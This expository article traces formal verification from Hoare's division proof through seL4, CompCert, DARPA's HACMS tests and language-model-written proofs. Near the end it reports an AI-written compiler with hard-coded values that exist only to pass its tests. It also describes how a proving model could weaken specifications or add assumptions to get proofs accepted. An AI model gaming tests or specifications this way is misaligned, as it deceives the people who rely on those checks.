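# Replacing trial and adjustment with specification and proof: the formal methods program and its limits for learning systems

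## What did the formal methods program set out to replace?

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, building and checking computer systems. An engineer who uses them writes down what a system must do or must never do, in a language with exact rules, and then proves mathematically that the system complies. For most software, someone instead writes code that looks right, runs it, changes what goes wrong, and repeats this until the code behaves well enough. Since the 1960s, some researchers have tried to replace that cycle, or at least a large part of it, with specification and proof.

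### Design and adaptation

Edmonds (2004), in *Using the Experimental Method to Produce Reliable Self-Organised Systems*, distinguishes between an "engineering" and an "adaptive" approach to producing a system. In the engineering approach, people decide what the system is for, design something that would do it, and build to the design. The adaptive approach starts with a system that already runs, however badly, and changes it in response to what it does. Examples include debugging, biological evolution, and the training of a neural network, where an algorithm makes a vast number of small adjustments and nobody needs to know why any one of them helped. Methods of this kind can be called "adaptive tuning".

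Edmonds did not think engineers could do without trial and adjustment. He argued that making self-organised software reliable will necessarily take a good deal of adaptation, since its overall behaviour arises from local interactions among its parts with no central control. Edmonds (2008) later went further in *System Farming*, urging the people who run complex distributed systems to move from designing them once beforehand to managing them continually afterwards, and from optimising a system to simply preventing disasters.

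In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Edmonds and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the approach he was criticising the formal specification strategy. Designers agree the goals, write a specification that would meet them, and implement a system that meets the specification. But the goals may not suit the place where the system ends up, the specification may not deliver the goals, and the code may not follow the specification. Edmonds and Bryson granted that the strategy works well in situations that are simple, static and open to analysis. They thought such situations were becoming rare, because people change their habits as soon as a new system arrives. A program that detects fraud, for example, changes the kind of fraud people attempt. They also argued from computability theory that no general procedure can match programs to specifications.

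### What a proof is about

The specification for a lift controller might state that the doors are never open while the car moves, written in logic so that it has only one reading. A proof about the controller also needs an environment model, which is a set of formal assumptions about the world, such as that the door sensor is accurate and that the motor stops within half a second of the command. Verification means showing that the controller meets the specification under those assumptions.

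Validation is separate from verification and checks whether a system that meets its specification does what its users need. A lift that never leaves the ground floor passes verification against the rule about the doors, but it fails validation because tenants need to reach other floors.

### Division by repeated subtraction

Deductive proof is the oldest of the main techniques, and a five-line program is enough to show how it works. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare used this example in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) to demonstrate a logic for reasoning about programs. The program divides a whole number x by a whole number y without a division instruction, by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions.

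```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

When the program finishes, q should hold the quotient and r the remainder. Hoare wrote such claims as P {Q} R, now called a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q runs, the postcondition R is true when Q finishes. Here the precondition is that x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the school definition of division with remainder.

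The loop is the hard part. How many times it runs depends on the inputs, so no one can go through the passes one by one for every x and y. The way round this is to find a statement that stays true however often the loop runs, which is called an invariant. For the division program the invariant is x = q·y + r, with r at least 0. Dividing 17 by 5 gives these values:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·y + r |
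|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

The last column stays the same on every row, even though both variables change. To prove that this happens for all permitted inputs, we start before the first pass, when q is 0 and r is x. At that point q·y + r = 0·y + x = x, and r is at least 0 because x is.

Now suppose that the invariant holds and the loop is about to run once more, which means that r ≥ y. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, so the sum becomes

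(q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + y + r − y = q·y + r,

and that equals x by assumption. The new r is still at least 0, because the loop subtracts y only when r is at least as large. So each pass preserves the invariant, and it holds after any number of passes.

When the loop stops, its test has just failed, so r < y. Add that to the invariant and the result is the postcondition.

The proof must also show that the loop stops. Since y is above 0, every pass lowers r by at least 1. The value of r starts at x and cannot fall below 0, so the loop makes at most x passes. If y were 0, r would never change, so the test r ≥ y would always hold and q would increase forever.

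Hoare's own version of the proof has twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma or a rule, and he admitted that it is tedious. The central axiom, for assignment, works backwards from the result. For something to be true of r after the instruction r := r − y, it must be true of r − y before it. So for x = q·y + r to hold at the end of a pass through the loop, x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) must hold at the beginning, and this simplifies to the invariant, x = q·y + r. One rule joins the proofs of consecutive instructions when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. Another rule covers loops. If P holds before the loop and the body preserves P whenever the loop's test is true, then when the loop ends, P still holds and the test is false.

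The theorem that Hoare proved has no precondition, so it covers the case y = 0, in which the program never finishes. The theorem still holds there because a triple applies only to runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination, but the American computer scientist Robert Floyd had already shown how to do that. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached to each point of a program a quantity from a well-ordered set (one with no infinite decreasing sequence, such as the positive integers) and required every step to lower it. In the argument above, r is the quantity that decreases with each pass.

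These ideas are still used today with little change. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre redid Floyd's examples, including integer division, in the proof tool Why3. The programmer writes the invariant and the decreasing quantity beside the loop, and the tool generates the statements to be proved. Filliâtre notes that Floyd's decreasing quantity for division was more complicated than needed here.

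A test teaches something much narrower. Running the program on 17 and 5 shows that it works for 17 and 5. Suppose someone had typed r > y in place of r ≥ y. The faulty program still divides 17 by 5 correctly, and 3 by 7, and 100 by 9. It fails only when x is a positive multiple of y: for 20 and 4 it stops with quotient 4 and remainder 4. A tester who tries no such pair will notice nothing, whereas anyone who attempts the proof gets stuck at the last step, because the failure of r > y yields only r ≤ y. Trying every input is no way out either. Two 32-bit numbers form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and at a billion runs a second that takes nearly six hundred years. (A good tester would try an exact multiple early on, though. Tests that someone has chosen with skill find far more than their number suggests, and this turned out to be important.)

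### Searching a model, and deriving a program

Finding the invariant takes a person who understands the program. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) describes deductive verification as extremely expressive and dependent on its user to guide the proof. Model checking, which Urban associates with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, replaces that guidance with a search. An engineer models the system as a finite set of states and the permitted moves between them. The model checker starts at the initial state and follows every permitted move from each state it reaches until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it prints the path that led there.

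Two programs that share a printer can each be idle, waiting or printing. Together they have nine states, and the specification forbids the one in which both are printing. A person can check nine states by hand. Ten programs have 59,049 combined states, and thirty have about 2 × 10¹⁴, so much research has gone into ways to avoid checking them one at a time.

Urban calls model checking sound and complete with respect to the model. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. These guarantees apply only to the model, and the software may do things that the model leaves out. Another technique, abstract interpretation, analyses the code itself, using ranges or other approximations in place of exact values. It is automatic and sound but generally not complete, so it occasionally raises an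 alarm about a correct program.

Deductive proof and model checking can both start from a finished design, whereas refinement starts from the specification and turns it into code in steps, each with a proof that it preserves the properties of the previous step. For the division program, the specification requires that x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y. Setting q to 0 and r to x satisfies the first two conditions. To satisfy the third, the designer adds a loop that runs while r ≥ y and keeps the first two true. Each pass must reduce r, so it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q to keep the equation true. This produces the same program as before, but the designer doesn't have to write it first and then look for an invariant.

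The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove their programs correct as a matter of course. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he argued that they should develop the proof and the program together, because writing the proof afterward would only add to their burden.

### How much was proof meant to replace?

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the whole subject to three articles, which had different aims: one by Alan Turing from 1949 on checking a large routine, one by Floyd and one by Hoare.

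Floyd wanted a rigorous standard for proofs about programs. He drew a program as a flowchart and attached a proposition to every connection. For each command, one proves that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true. The correctness of the whole program follows by induction on the number of commands executed. He also saw that a machine could do much of the work. The programmer would supply a proposition at the entrances and one in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the rest and try to complete the proof.

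Hoare started from the claim that everything a program will do can, in principle, be deduced from its text. In practice, he said, programmers tried a program on particular cases, modified it when the results were wrong, and after a reasonable variety of successes believed that it would always work. This often took more than half the time spent on a project, he wrote, and two thirds or more of the cost once machine time was counted realistically. If people could prove the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence in the results would be limited only by the reliability of the electronics. He did not expect this soon. His rules left out arrays, files, recursion and parallel execution, among other things, and he thought proof would be hard even for very able programmers and perhaps possible only for simple designs.

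The strong aim of formal methods was that a program should be right before its first run and need no tuning. The modest aim was that fewer errors should reach the tests, and that proof should be used where tests are weakest. Dijkstra came closest to holding the strong aim. In his 1972 lecture he said that effective programmers should not waste their time debugging, because they should not introduce the bugs in the first place. Hoare leaned the same way in 1969, with the reservations just given. Edmonds and Bryson criticize a "pure design approach", which resembles the strong aim, but they concede that it is a straw man because nobody relies on formal specification alone except for toy problems. They object to the emphasis of research on multi-agent systems. They cite an adage that programming is 10% design and implementation and 90% debugging, and complain that researchers in the field write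 almost entirely about the 10%. The adage is not a measurement, but Hoare's estimate of the cost of testing points in the same direction.

### Reliability without proof

By the 1990s, the strong aim was challenged by the fact that software had become enormous and mostly worked, though hardly any of it had been proved correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) tried to explain this with the help of programmers and managers in industry. By crude estimates, professionally written programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Twenty years earlier, one could reasonably have predicted that such errors would severely limit the size of software. Yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis by Mackenzie, which found that software errors explained only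 about ten of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

Hoare's explanation was ordinary engineering practice. Managers made designers defend their work before experienced colleagues at every stage. Good testers treated a failed test as evidence against the methods that had produced the code, and changed the methods. Programmers also over-engineered their systems. In one kind of system, small checking programs went through the main tables and reset any record that looked suspicious, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The resets lose some data, which is tolerable in a telephone exchange but, Hoare noted, not in air traffic control.

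Debugging was the puzzling part, because removing errors one at a time should make little difference when there are so many. Hoare compared the errors to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites immediately and one that hardly ever bites. People use even the most general software in stereotyped ways, so the first tests and the first customers run into nearly all of the errors of the first kind, while the others remain in the code. Suppose users report a hundred new errors a year, each expected to recur only once in five thousand years. The code must then contain around half a million such errors, and correcting each one as it appears would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by a fifth. Hoare offered the two populations as a conjecture and asked for someone to check it against real systems.

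Proof had played a small direct part in all this, but Hoare credited theory with a larger indirect influence. He traced programming without jumps, strict checking of data types, and the hiding of a module's internal details partly to attempts to formalise reasoning about programs. He advised researchers keen on proof to concentrate on areas such as synchronisation and recovery from partial failure, where tests can miss a timing-dependent error for years before it costs millions.

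This is good evidence against the old prediction that large unproved software would collapse, but weaker evidence that tuning is enough. Deaths are a narrow measure of harm, and Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, cites an official American estimate that programming errors cost the world economy tens of billions of dollars a year. The account of debugging also assumes that users aren't looking for faults, but attackers search out the paths that ordinary customers never take. Hoare wrote that no reasonable test strategy could remove the weaknesses they exploit. In his account, these attacks led the software industry to turn to verification, rather than any fatal accident.

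By 2009, Tony Hoare thought his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, when each provides evidence that supports the other. At Microsoft he had found programmers using assertions, the statements his logic attaches to a program, mainly to catch errors during overnight tests. He still hoped that programming errors would one day be too few to matter. Even then, he added, engineers would sometimes find that a test cost less than a precise specification, and no verification would protect them from errors in the specification itself.

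## How much working software and hardware has been built and proved this way?

In the same year that Hoare published these second thoughts, a group at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving the functional correctness of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel. Functional correctness means that a program's behaviour always matches a full specification of what it should do. Proofs this strong still cover only small programs. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, estimate that the most demanding tools can handle around 100,000 lines of code. Narrower guarantees, such as that a program never divides by zero, can be proved for far larger programs.

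### The three layers of seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. The seL4 microkernel passes messages between programs, controls their access to memory and switches the processor between them, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The first proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine.

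The group described the kernel at three levels of detail:

| Layer | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each call to the kernel does, but not how | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | The kernel that runs on the machine | 8,700 lines |

The layers differ in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next. The abstract specification lets it choose any program that is ready. The executable specification has it go through queues in order of priority, and the C code does the same with pointers and linked lists.

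Refinement proofs connect the layers. The first shows that whenever the C code and the executable specification are in matching states and the C code takes a step, the executable specification permits a step that leads to matching states again. The C code can therefore never do anything that the executable specification rules out. A second proof of the same form connects the executable specification to the abstract one. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code, which is about three times as long as the abstract specification in the same notation.

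The group wrote all this in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. The middle layer came from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which the designers refined by trial. They connected the prototype to a simulated processor, ran real programs on it, and changed the design when they did not like the result. Operating-system developers could work on the prototype without learning Isabelle, and a translation program then converted it into Isabelle for the people writing the proofs.

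### Why one pointer check is enough

The division program in the previous section needed only one invariant. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 for seL4, and the kernel has to preserve all of them whatever calls programs make to it. Proving them took 80% of the effort of connecting the top two layers.

One group of invariants makes it safe to reuse memory. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to the old contents. Programs in seL4 access things through capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel keeps and that programs cannot forge. The kernel also keeps a tree that records which capability came from which. To reuse a block, it only checks whether the block's own capability has any descendants in the tree, which is quick and avoids a slow search of the whole machine for references.

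Several invariants together show that this is enough. Every object in use has a capability to it, and every capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability, so if the block's capability has no descendants, no object in the block is in use. Another invariant guarantees that whenever one object refers to a second, the kernel can find that reference by starting from the second. This rules out a forgotten reference from elsewhere. The provers then had to show that deleting the object preserves all of these invariants.

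### What the proof cost and what it found

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and eleven into seL4 itself. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle with its libraries, or about 23 lines for every line of C. (Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines, but that figure includes specifications and later proofs.)

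Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put this at $362 per line of code, and expect a team repeating the exercise on a new kernel to need 8 person-years in all. They compare it with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a high level of security certification that still requires less proof. (Their 2009 paper gave $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo.) This comparison is fair only if the alternative to seL4 is certified software. A standard cost formula gives 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of the same size with no assurance, so seL4 took nearly six times as much work.

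By the time the group started to verify the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and other developers were moving it to a different processor. This work had turned up 16 defects, and the group found another 144 during verification. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Student projects are not a thorough test campaign, so these counts don't fairly compare proof with testing, but they show how many simple mistakes can remain in code that people already use. The design had needed more serious repairs. While connecting the top two layers, the group had made some 500 changes to the specifications, about half of them to fix bugs.

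Once the kernel had been proved correct, further proofs took less effort. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because the group could work on the abstract specification alone. The corresponding proof for reading data took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into making the abstract specification deterministic. Showing that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code took another two person-years. This removed the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold.

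### Tuning the proved kernel

Programs on a microkernel communicate constantly, so its designers care most about how many processor cycles it takes to deliver a message. In 2009 the seL4 group had a fast but unproved route for short messages that took 224 cycles, against 206 for a rival kernel whose route was hand-written in assembly language. When the group later proved the seL4 route, they found mistakes in a few rare cases, and the extra checks that fixed these raised the figure to 259. Further work lowered it to 227. By 2014 the group also had an unproved version that took 188. They saw no obstacle in principle to proving it, but new processors kept changing which optimisations were worthwhile, and each optimisation brought a smaller gain for the work of a new proof.

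Delays needed similar work. Some users must know the longest time the kernel can keep an urgent signal waiting. The group built a tool to calculate this and got an answer of around one second, which is too long to be useful for controlling a machine. They redesigned the slow paths that the tool reported and brought the guaranteed limit down to about half a millisecond. One change to the scheduler required nine person-months of proof. When Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014, they had not yet proved all of these changes.

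People still ran the kernel, measured it and adjusted it, but each adjustment now meant updating the proof too. Someone added a new kernel call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week, because the call only combined existing ones. Adding interrupts and new memory structures took a few months to design and write, and another one and a half to two person-years to prove. One optimisation changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. But the group no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the proved code, which is a large part of the work on most software.

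### Attacking a quadcopter and a helicopter

Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA tested these techniques on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). It hired professional attackers, the Red Team, and gave them six weeks with each vehicle's documentation and source code. At the start they had little trouble. They connected to a commercial quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people, in less than an hour.

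The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory meant for it. They proved that the quadcopter discards every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every proper message that reaches it eventually has its effect on the motors. After 16 months the Red Team tried again for six weeks and could not break in.

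This alone is weak evidence for proof, since the original quadcopter had no security and simply checking who had sent a message would have stopped many attacks. In the next, more convincing test, the researchers put seL4 on the communication computer and divided the computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for Linux with an unproved video-processing program. They gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. During a flight of the quadcopter, the attackers wrecked the video program, but the flight software carried on as before. In six weeks they found no way out of their partition on either vehicle.

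Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof of full functional correctness. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, and the team relied on seL4 to shield it from the outside world. In the last phase they added a proved monitor that keeps the helicopter inside a set area, whatever commands the other software sends. Earlier, Boeing's safety pilot had noticed no difference in handling when the helicopter ran the new code.

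These accounts come from the people who managed the programme and built the software, but the Red Team also wrote in its final report that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems in service. The Red Team was not allowed to attack the hardware, and nobody claimed that the software could prevent radio jamming.

### Where seL4 runs now

The Chinese carmaker NIO has built seL4 into production electric cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, also mentions an air-to-ground communication system and national security systems that he does not describe. Heiser helped create the kernel, so he is well informed but not neutral. He puts the proofs at well over a million lines. They cover several kinds of processor, but only with a single core.

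According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft completed two large proofs in 2026. The first proves that the kernel keeps data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors. The second proves that a version that runs critical and less critical real-time tasks together is functionally correct on RISC-V processors. Cars need that version, and Heiser had expected its verification to finish in 2027.

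Heiser thinks adoption has been slow because the kernel does so little. It has no file system, networking or drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most of the successful products came from teams that worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates from the creators' university.

### A compiler and some smaller programs

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce an error into a correct program. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy built at the French institute INRIA, compiles the large subset of C that the aviation industry uses. Leroy proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. He wrote the proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and used Coq to generate the compiler from the same development as the proof. According to Fisher and colleagues, the code and proof together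 total 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

They suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. A compiler's specification is short, because the meaning of the source code determines what the machine code must do, while a microkernel's takes thousands of lines. CompCert also consists of more than ten passes that each change the program a little, so Leroy could prove each pass correct separately and combine the proofs, whereas nearly every part of seL4 depends on the others.

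The best evidence about CompCert in use comes from John Regehr's group, which generated random C programs and looked for compilers that translated them wrongly. By 2011 the group had reported 325 bugs in various compilers. They found a few around CompCert too, in parts that the proof did not cover, but after six years of processor time they had found no wrong translation by its proved passes. Every other compiler they tried had bugs in the corresponding part. Because the test compared proved and unproved programs that do the same job, it is better evidence than an account of any single system. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with gcc at its second level of optimisation.

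Fisher and colleagues collected figures for six other proved programs. These were research prototypes, which may be one reason why they took less work:

| System | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 with proof | under 5 | 80% of a comparable file system |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems side by side | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | less than 2 times slower on most tests |
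| SHA-256 and HMAC, cryptographic functions | 407 of code, 14,400 of proof | not given | equal to OpenSSL |
| RockSalt, a checker for untrusted browser code | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | under 2 | faster than Google's checker |
| Nucleus, which reclaims unused memory | 6,000 with proof | 0.75 | competitive |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 with proof | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

The slower programs are slow because researchers tend to stop optimizing when the speed is good enough. The proofs themselves do not slow a program down, but developers make programs faster by adding special cases, and each one needs its own proof.

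### Trains, aircraft and processors

A decade before seL4, engineers used refinement to build control software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. The supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical part with the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised. The engineers refined an abstract model, and a program translated the final version into about 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. They had to prove nearly 28,000 separate statements for this code. They skipped unit tests, which check small pieces of a program in isolation, and reported that later tests and the first years of service revealed no bugs in the proved software. The less critical software on the line had no such proof.

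Airbus had the narrower aim of verifying that its flight-control software would never produce a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, overflowing a number or reading past the end of a table. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and his colleagues developed in Paris, checks this using abstract interpretation. In 2003 it analysed 132,000 lines of C from the Airbus A340 in under an hour and a half and raised no false alarms. Nobody had to write an invariant. But the result doesn't show whether the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot, and the developers had tuned the analyser a good deal to get it. They had run it on this kind of software and added more precise approximations until the false alarms went away.

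Processor makers turned to proof after an expensive mistake. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions slightly wrong. A lookup table in the chip was missing a few entries, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. A circuit can't be corrected by sending out an update, as a program can, and nobody disputes the specification of arithmetic, so Intel and its competitor AMD both began to prove their arithmetic circuits correct. For the Core i7 processor of 2008, Intel's engineers made proof the main way of checking the part that carries out instructions, and dropped the simulation tests they would previously have used to cover it. Proof replaced a large amount of testing, but only for that part of the chip. The engineers still relied on measurement to find out whether a processor was fast enough or used too much power.

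### Cloud services and cryptography

In 2011, engineers in Amazon's cloud division began to describe the designs of their distributed systems in TLA+, a specification language by the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and to test those descriptions with a model checker. They found a fault in the database service DynamoDB that could lose data, but only after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Reviews and extensive testing had missed it. Fisher and colleagues write that a one-in-a-million event happens every second on systems of that size, and that people are bad at imagining such events.

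Checking a model does not check the code, so Amazon combines TLA+ with other methods. In 2025 its engineers Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described the range, from full proofs for a few components, including a language for access rules, to random testing and deliberately injecting faults into running services. This practice is closer to Hoare's later view that proof and testing support each other than to his hopes of 1969.

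Of all software with a proof of functional correctness, ordinary users are most likely to run cryptographic code. The mathematical definition of an encryption function is short and public, the code is small and rarely changes, and one wrong digit in a rare case may give an attacker a way in. Programmers also write such code by hand for speed, which makes errors likely. In 2017 Mozilla added functions from HACL*, a proved library, to Firefox. Google's Chrome uses proved code from another project for some of the arithmetic behind secure connections, and the Linux kernel contains code from both projects. In 2025 the developers of the Python language replaced its standard hash functions with versions from HACL*. These proofs usually establish that the code computes the right function, and some also establish that its running time reveals nothing about secret keys. They do not establish that the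 cipher itself is hard to break, for which cryptographers still rely on years of failed attacks.

### When full proof was worth the money

Nearly all programs with a proof of functional correctness are small parts that many other programs rely on. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling a specification makes the proof about four times as much work. A large program can avoid some of this extra work if it divides into independent modules, as CompCert does. Stability matters too, as the effort of changing seL4 showed. The 20 person-years were reasonable for a kernel, which can serve thousands of products with little change, but would not have been for a program that is rewritten every year.

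Fisher and colleagues recommend writing the program and the proof together, as Dijkstra had urged in 1972. Programmers who know that a proof is coming can choose the version that is easier to prove, and nobody has to work out afterward what an existing program's programmers intended. Fisher and colleagues also advise against proving everything. The HACMS teams left Linux and the video program as they were and concentrated on the parts that isolated both from the flight controls.

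For software that is large and changes daily, companies have settled for checking weaker properties. Fisher and colleagues report that Facebook's analyser Infer checks each change to the company's code in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with its warnings before they can submit the change. Infer checks only for uses of missing data and for resources that a program fails to release. Developers learn everything else about an app, including whether users like it, by trying it out.

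Even in the best-funded projects, requirements remained a matter of judgment that proof could not settle. The designers of the HACMS vehicles decided that the software should never refuse an order from its legitimate operator, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because a military user might have a reason for it. Cofer and colleagues explain this choice as an assumption about what such users need.

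It is also not always clear that the expense pays off. The cost of a flaw is difficult to estimate when the danger comes from an intelligent attacker, and software companies have traditionally not had to pay for the damage their bugs cause. Fisher and colleagues think that more companies would find proof a good investment if they had to pay for that damage. Even then, they would need people who can do it, and by a 2006 estimate the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts.

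## How far do machine-written proofs extend it?

Language models can now do much of the work that used to need one of these experts. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that this would make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. He argued that for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Few companies would pay for half a person-day of proof per line of code, as seL4 required. If a model writes the proof, it may cost less than the bugs. Kleppmann also wanted proofs for code written by models, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than review the code himself. He imagined full automation within a few years, and suspected that the slowest part would be getting people to realise that it works.

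### Proposing and checking

The usual method is a loop that starts with a specification and often an existing program. A language model proposes whatever is missing, which may be code, an invariant, a lemma or a whole proof. A checker accepts the proposal or returns an error, and the model uses the error to try again. In *KVerus* (2026), the retry step is a short prompt containing the Rust code, the error message from Verus, a verifier for Rust, and an instruction to produce a version that passes.

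A model's wrong guesses take up time but don't affect the correctness of the finished proof. For the division program from the first section, suppose a model proposes the invariant x = q·y + r but omits the condition that r must be at least 0. The checker confirms that the invariant holds at the start and that every pass preserves it, but it fails to derive 0 ≤ r at the end and reports that as an error. The model adds r ≥ 0, and the checker accepts the proof. If the model had added r ≤ y instead, the checker would have rejected it immediately, because r starts at x and x can be larger than y.

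An unreliable model can produce a reliable proof because a checker tests each attempt. Suppose a model gets a certain proof right once in twenty attempts. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give it a 99.4% chance of at least one success, which the checker will identify. If the claim is false, a sound checker rejects every attempt, however many the model makes.

Tests don't have this property, because a pass is weaker evidence the more programs a model tries. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a set of tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred will pass. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, describes a C compiler that a team of AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but it also contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy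 the test suite.

The loop is safe only if the model can change the proof and nothing else. Otherwise, it could get a proof accepted by changing the program, weakening the specification, or adding the claim as an assumption. The KVerus prompt asks the model to preserve the original intent, but the model may not comply, so something outside the model has to compare the files. The proof checker must also be correct. De Moura wants it to be a few thousand lines long, with independent versions that cross-check each other. Lean (2026) lists several, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a bug in Lean's kernel in 2026 suggests the precaution is sensible.

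The AI systems that write these proofs are themselves products of adaptive tuning. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, explains that AI systems learn to write better Lean code through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Nobody wrote a specification for such a system or proved anything about how it works. De Moura's design doesn't require this, because it places the AI outside the trusted base. Edmonds treated design and adaptation as two ways to produce a system. Here adaptation produces the prover, whose output is still subject to specification and proof.

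### A compression library in a week

De Moura wants to use this method to rebuild the software that everything else depends on: cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers. He thinks AI is producing code faster than people can review it. He also expects proved components to combine well. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, whereas proofs against a shared specification can be joined, as Leroy joined the passes of CompCert. (The join works only if each component satisfies whatever the other's proof assumes.)

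De Moura's main evidence is lean-zip, an experiment by Kim Morrison at the organisation that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, convert the C compression library zlib to Lean with little guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests. The theorems and their proofs came next. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way when de Moura wrote in February 2026. An account of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) puts the proof at 32,000 lines and the time at about a week.

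The main theorem covers every compression level and every input smaller than 1 GiB:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The size limit comes from the need to prove that the function finishes, not from compression. The plain requirement, that decompressing should return the original data, has no such limit. Lean needs evidence that a function finishes, and programmers often supply it with a counter, called fuel, that falls at every step, much like Floyd's decreasing quantity. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out, and Claude made the input limit small enough to show this. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By June, Lean's presentation had a version of the theorem that lets the caller set the maximum size.

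On its own, the equation also doesn't establish that files get smaller or that other programs can read them, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. To check those properties, users of lean-zip have to read the definitions behind the theorem or rely on the tests that Claude's version passed.

De Moura grants that zlib is an easy case, since it does one thing at a time and has a clear published standard. But he says nobody had expected even this to be possible yet.

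### The machine code of 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a much larger project with a narrower aim. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing runs code on vast numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that feed arbitrary bytes to some of the library's functions.

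Claude turned these test programs into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points will not crash on any input that meets stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

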